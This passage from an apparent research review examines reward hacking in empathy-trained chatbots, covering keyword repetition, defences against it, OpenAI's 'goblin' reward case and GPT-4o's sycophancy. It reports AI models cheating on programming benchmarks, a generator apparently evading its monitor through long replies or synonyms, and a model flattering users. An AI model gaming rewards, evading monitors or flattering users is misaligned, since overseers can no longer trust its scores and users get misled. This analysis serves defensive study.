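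If keyword repetition gained 1.4 points and a monitor caught 80 percent of it, the penalty would have to exceed 1.75 points to outweigh the gain on average. A program that counts words catches every exact repeat, which is a large advantage over any learned monitor.

A generator can also learn to evade the monitor. In the benchmark runs that ended in cheating, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one run, replies grew unusually long, and the LLM judge was worse at checking long replies. There were too few runs to prove that the model was evading the monitor, but a generator could similarly get around a word count by using synonyms.

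*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes an intermediate option, also tested on programming. It uses the model's activations to score how strongly a reply resembles a shortcut, and the higher the score, the less that reply influences the update. This suppressed cheating. A similar score for empty sympathy might catch synonyms that a word count misses, but developers would need examples of empty sympathy to build it.

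These monitors all require some idea of what to look for, but the penalties by Baldo and colleagues do not, because a language model adds them as faults appear. By the end of training, the counsellor trained with these penalties showed fewer than two of the listed faults per reply, compared with more than four for the counsellor trained without them. The discovery step runs in the background, but checking every reply takes extra computation. A penalty also cannot be added until a fault has appeared in at least two groups of sampled replies. This delay would hardly matter for keyword repetition, because strings of repeated words are so easy to see.

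### Asking for the exploit during training

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the exploit or calls it acceptable, then remove the instruction when people use the model. They hope the model will associate the exploit with the instruction and stop using the exploit when the instruction is gone.

Training models with an instruction and then removing it gave modest and unreliable protection in the programming benchmark. Some models rarely cheated once the instruction was removed, but others had learned to cheat almost all the time. The instruction that protected best, which also explained the loophole, reduced performance the most.

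*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar ranking. Every defence it compared, including inoculation prompting, kept cheating below 20 percent, but only two preserved performance on the real task. One penalised detected cheating by a fixed amount. The other removed every example of cheating from the warm-start data, which kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Stronger penalties also reduced cheating on new tasks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate fell from 38 to 15 percent on one set of programming problems and from 14 to 3 percent on another.

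Inoculation prompting seems a poor match for the Mandarin chatbot. Its small GPT-2 generator had no training in following instructions, so a request to repeat sympathetic words would have had little effect. A modern chatbot could follow the request, but any repetition that remained after training would reach users. Cleaning the warm-start data is easier and more promising. A few lines of code could delete repetitive replies, which would make keyword repetition rarer at the start of reinforcement learning, when the generator first learns which replies earn high rewards.

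### Comparison with a repetition penalty

A repetition penalty takes fewer resources than any general defence and more directly targets the fault that Law and colleagues reported. The general defences cover more kinds of exploit, but several depend on scorers that may, like the empathy classifier, give higher scores to sympathetic words. The table's judgements are rough because nobody has tested the defences side by side on an empathy reward.

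| Defence | Extra cost | Likely effect on keyword repetition | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| repetition penalty | almost none | strong for exact repeats, none for synonyms | discourages useful repetition |
| KL penalty or early stopping | small | delays or limits it | limits real improvement too |
| retrained discriminator | human replies and regular retraining | probably strong, including stock phrases | favours ordinary human replies |
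| ensemble | several scorers | weak if they share the same ratings | lower rewards for unusual good replies |
| bounded reward | almost none | limits long strings, allows the first repeats | less reward for late improvements |
| fresh labels | raters' time | strong once raters have seen it | new exploits may replace it |
| adversarial training | about three times the computing | uncertain without human checks | new exploits may replace it |
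| monitor with penalties | a check on every reply | strong if it catches most cases | good replies lose points by mistake |

Defences are worth combining when one corrects another's weakness. If the reward is bounded, a smaller penalty is enough to deter repetition, and a smaller penalty does less harm to a counsellor's deliberate repeats. Adding a modest KL penalty makes it harder for the generator to switch to strings of unusual synonyms. None of these defences requires another learned scorer, so even a small team could use them.

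*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each component added to the reward gives the generator something new to exploit, as the Mandarin chatbot's semantic reward did. A bound or a word count is simple enough for developers to predict how a generator might get around it, but an LLM judge is not, so a team that adds one should keep reading sample replies throughout training.

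## Evidence from deployed chatbots

No company appears to have reported a public chatbot that repeated emotional keywords because of an empathy reward. In the best-documented related case, a reward for a playful tone made ChatGPT use the word "goblin" more often.

### The goblin reward in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of using creature metaphors to "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could select. A system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message) told the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI also used a reward designed to encourage this personality, which gave particularly high scores to metaphors about creatures.

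The first clear sign came after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. OpenAI's post doesn't give the starting frequency of either word, so both may still have been rare.

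The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The system prompt, which included an instruction to use playful language, could account for some of this. But mentions also seemed to rise from one model to the next, which made the team suspect the training.

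To find the cause, the team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither, and to check how each reward signal had scored them. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit.

The 76.2 percent figure is a share of datasets, not of replies that mentioned goblins. It doesn't measure how much extra reward the words earned, and OpenAI does not publish that amount.

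Comparing outputs for the same task rules out differences in topic, but the outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the text again would show whether the word itself raised the reward. OpenAI reports no such test. The word could have spread even if only the playful writing around it raised the reward.

### How the habit spread

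OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model was given the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins also became more common without that prompt. The team tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt. To use invented numbers, mentions might rise from 1 to 3 in 100 replies with the prompt and from 1 to 3 in 10,000 without it. The rate would triple in both conditions, though most mentions would still come from the Nerdy personality. This spread is plausible because the same parameters produce the replies in both conditions.

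OpenAI also describes a feedback loop caused by reusing the model's outputs in training. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring outputs contain a distinctive word, so training makes that word more frequent. Developers then use some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised training, which makes the model even more likely to produce the word. At that stage, the word can spread without a reward because the model is imitating its examples.

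The supervised training data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This increase fits the feedback loop, although OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the reused examples, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

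### The fixes

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses fell. It also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training data that contained creature words. If the feedback-loop explanation is right, both steps were necessary, because removing the reward alone would have left the word in the training data.

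GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. When employees testing the model in Codex noticed that it often mentioned goblins, OpenAI added an instruction against doing so. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the wording, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The instruction works like a repetition penalty applied during sampling. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction.

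A filter on creature words has a similar drawback to a repetition penalty because it can remove good text along with the bad, such as legitimate mentions of frogs. An empathy project that filtered out every reply containing "sorry" would lose many of its best examples, so it would have to judge whether each use was appropriate or remove only some of those replies. OpenAI's post doesn't report how often a model trained entirely after the fixes mentions creatures, so it doesn't show how well the fixes worked.

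### Likeness to keyword repetition

OpenAI's Nerdy reward, which favoured goblins, failed in a similar way to the Mandarin chatbot's empathy reward. In both cases, developers trained a model using a score for a quality of style that no formula can define, and found that the score favoured particular words. OpenAI doesn't describe how it computed the Nerdy reward, but it presumably used a learned model or an LLM judge, because a hand-written rule could hardly recognise playfulness. The case shows that a style reward can make even a leading commercial model overuse particular words.

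The goblin case, however, involved no empathy score. The Mandarin generator repeated words within a text, whereas ChatGPT's goblins recurred across many replies. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, and a penalty on repeated words within a reply would not have lowered such an answer's score. The "Okay" openings in the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues are a closer match.

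A moderate KL penalty might not have prevented the increase either. Under the formula for the optimal generator, a reward advantage of about 0.1 points would make rare goblin replies 2.75 times as common if β were 0.1. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used a KL penalty in this training.

Comparing word counts from many conversations across model versions revealed the problem, but only after somebody thought to count uses of "goblin". A developer of an empathetic chatbot could compare the frequencies of all words and short phrases between versions, which would also detect verbal tics that nobody had noticed.

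### User approval in GPT-4o's reward

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model, which reached all users on April 25, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

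OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the post gives no results from removing the changes one at a time. If it is correct, the balance between parts of the reward determined whether a fault stayed under control in both this case and the Mandarin one.

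The tests before launch mostly looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway. It started a full rollback three days after completing the release. In its first note on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

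The episode shows that rewarding approval can contribute to excessive validation in a public chatbot. It provides no evidence about favoured words, because OpenAI published no counts of words or phrases.

### Stock reassurance

OpenAI has also acknowledged stock phrases of reassurance in ChatGPT. In its release announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026), the company said the previous model could seem overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. It intended the new version to use fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." In one example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and the older model begins by telling them they are "not broken".

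These phrases are closer to keyword repetition than mentions of goblins are, because they are emotional language that the situation may not call for. But OpenAI doesn't say how often they occur or what causes them. The new model's sample answer drops the opening but still tells the user in three different ways that they may not be at fault. One example isn't enough to tell how the model usually behaves, but it shows why counting a particular phrase can overstate an improvement.

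In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025), mental health professionals criticised a prototype chatbot for overusing similar phrases, such as "That's great" and "That's wonderful". One objected that such praise doesn't tell people what was good about what they had said. The chatbot seemed to use these phrases most when users said little, which suggests they served as filler when it had few details to respond to, though the professionals' comments can't establish this.

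### Measured repetition in emotional support

The studies that include measurements mostly count supportive moves, such as validating a feeling or giving advice, rather than particular words. Zhan and colleagues, whose training experiments were described earlier, also compared 322 emotional-support conversations between people and older chatbots with 50 conversations between two people.

| Supporter | Overlap in word pairs between consecutive replies | Chance that a move recurs in the next reply |
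|---|---|---|
| human | 0.022 | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.100 | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 0.089 | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.119 | 50% |

The chatbots reused word pairs four to five times as much as the human supporters did, and repeated moves about twice as often. Reply length probably explains part of both differences, though perhaps not all, since the human replies averaged only 21 words. Using a move in one reply had a large effect on whether the chatbots used it in the next, but little effect for the human supporters.

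Repetition also seems to matter to users. Zhan and colleagues found that people were somewhat less willing to talk again to chatbots that repeated their moves more often, with a correlation of −0.29, though other faults in those chatbots could have contributed.

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, looked for a fixed order of moves in single replies to Reddit posts and found a common template. The reply restates the problem and validates the person's feelings, perhaps after an opening such as "I'm really sorry to hear that". It then alternates between advice or information and references to the person's situation, with further validation or encouragement in between.

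In their first study, this template matched 83 to 90 percent of replies from three models, and 40 percent of replies by people with a background in psychology. The researchers had developed the template on those same replies, so their second study was a fairer test. In that study, the template matched 60 to 83 percent of replies from three newer models, including GPT-4o, but only 6 percent of popular Reddit comments. The matched part covered most of the moves in a typical reply.

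The gap in the second study probably exaggerates how formulaic the models are. About 68 percent of the Reddit comments mentioned the writer's own experiences, which the template doesn't include. None of the model replies in the first study did so, and it would be misleading for a chatbot to claim that it had been through a divorce. Replies can also follow the same template of moves in many different wordings, so a shared template isn't evidence of repeated keywords.

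Readers in the first study gave the models' replies average empathy ratings of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the human replies. An empathy reward based on such ratings would probably favour the template, and the ratings would not discourage its overuse, because each one applies to a single reply. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that people may notice the pattern only after several interactions.

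*HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support conversations, provides similar evidence. The models it tested relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, whereas human supporters spread their replies more evenly over 15 strategies. The standard deviation of the strategy rates, which is higher when a few strategies dominate, was 16.3 for humans and between 20.8 and 22.9 for the model families.

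Most of the models named in these studies are now well out of date. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review that covers models released up to October 1, 2026, found few comparable measurements for the newest ones. Users' posts reported both persistent tics and clearer writing, but they can't show how common a tic is because nobody knows how many conversations had none.

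### Tracing a phrase to its cause

None of the studies of deployed chatbots tested why the repetition occurs. It could come from rewards, supervised examples, operators' instructions, safety rules about distressed users, or ordinary human writing, since people also write "I'm so sorry to hear that". Gueorguieva and colleagues found their template in models from three developers, so a fault in one company's reward is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

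Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of human feedback by comparing two public versions of Llama 3.2, the base model and one whose further training included learning from human preferences. Both continued the same 9,853 scientific abstracts. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the further-trained model used it 51.4 times. The rate for "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The second model had also received instruction and safety training, so the comparison alone doesn't show that human feedback caused the increases.

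Juzek and Ward asked people to choose between pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of the favoured words they contained. Participants chose the version with more of them in 52.4 percent of 4,039 choices. Optimisation can amplify this slight preference. In reward models fitted to pairwise choices, the difference in reward is usually the log odds of winning, which here is log(52.4/47.6), or about 0.1. At a β of 0.1, the optimal generator would multiply the likelihood of abstracts with more favoured words, relative to the others, by about 2.6, and at a β of 0.05 by nearly seven.

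The result was less clear for "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. Participants chose the wordier version only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained this word. They may have come to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, or its use may have increased for another reason. Scientific abstracts are also very different from emotional support, where words of sympathy are often appropriate.

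Outside observers can measure how often a phrase occurs, whether it fits the situation and whether its frequency changes between versions. Wu and colleagues propose reporting the share of replies that contain each phrase and the share in which a human judge finds it unnecessary or inappropriate. Observers also need to record dates, because companies sometimes replace a model without changing its name. Xiaomi did this with MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 25, 2026, three days after its release, to reduce repeated actions.

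Linking a chatbot's repeated phrase to a particular reward requires access to the training process. OpenAI could identify the reward that favored mentions of goblins because it had the outputs from training, their scores under each reward signal, and the rate of goblin mentions over time. A company could run the same audit for sympathy by comparing the reward scores of replies to the same message with and without "I'm so sorry to hear that". No company appears to have published such an audit for sympathy.
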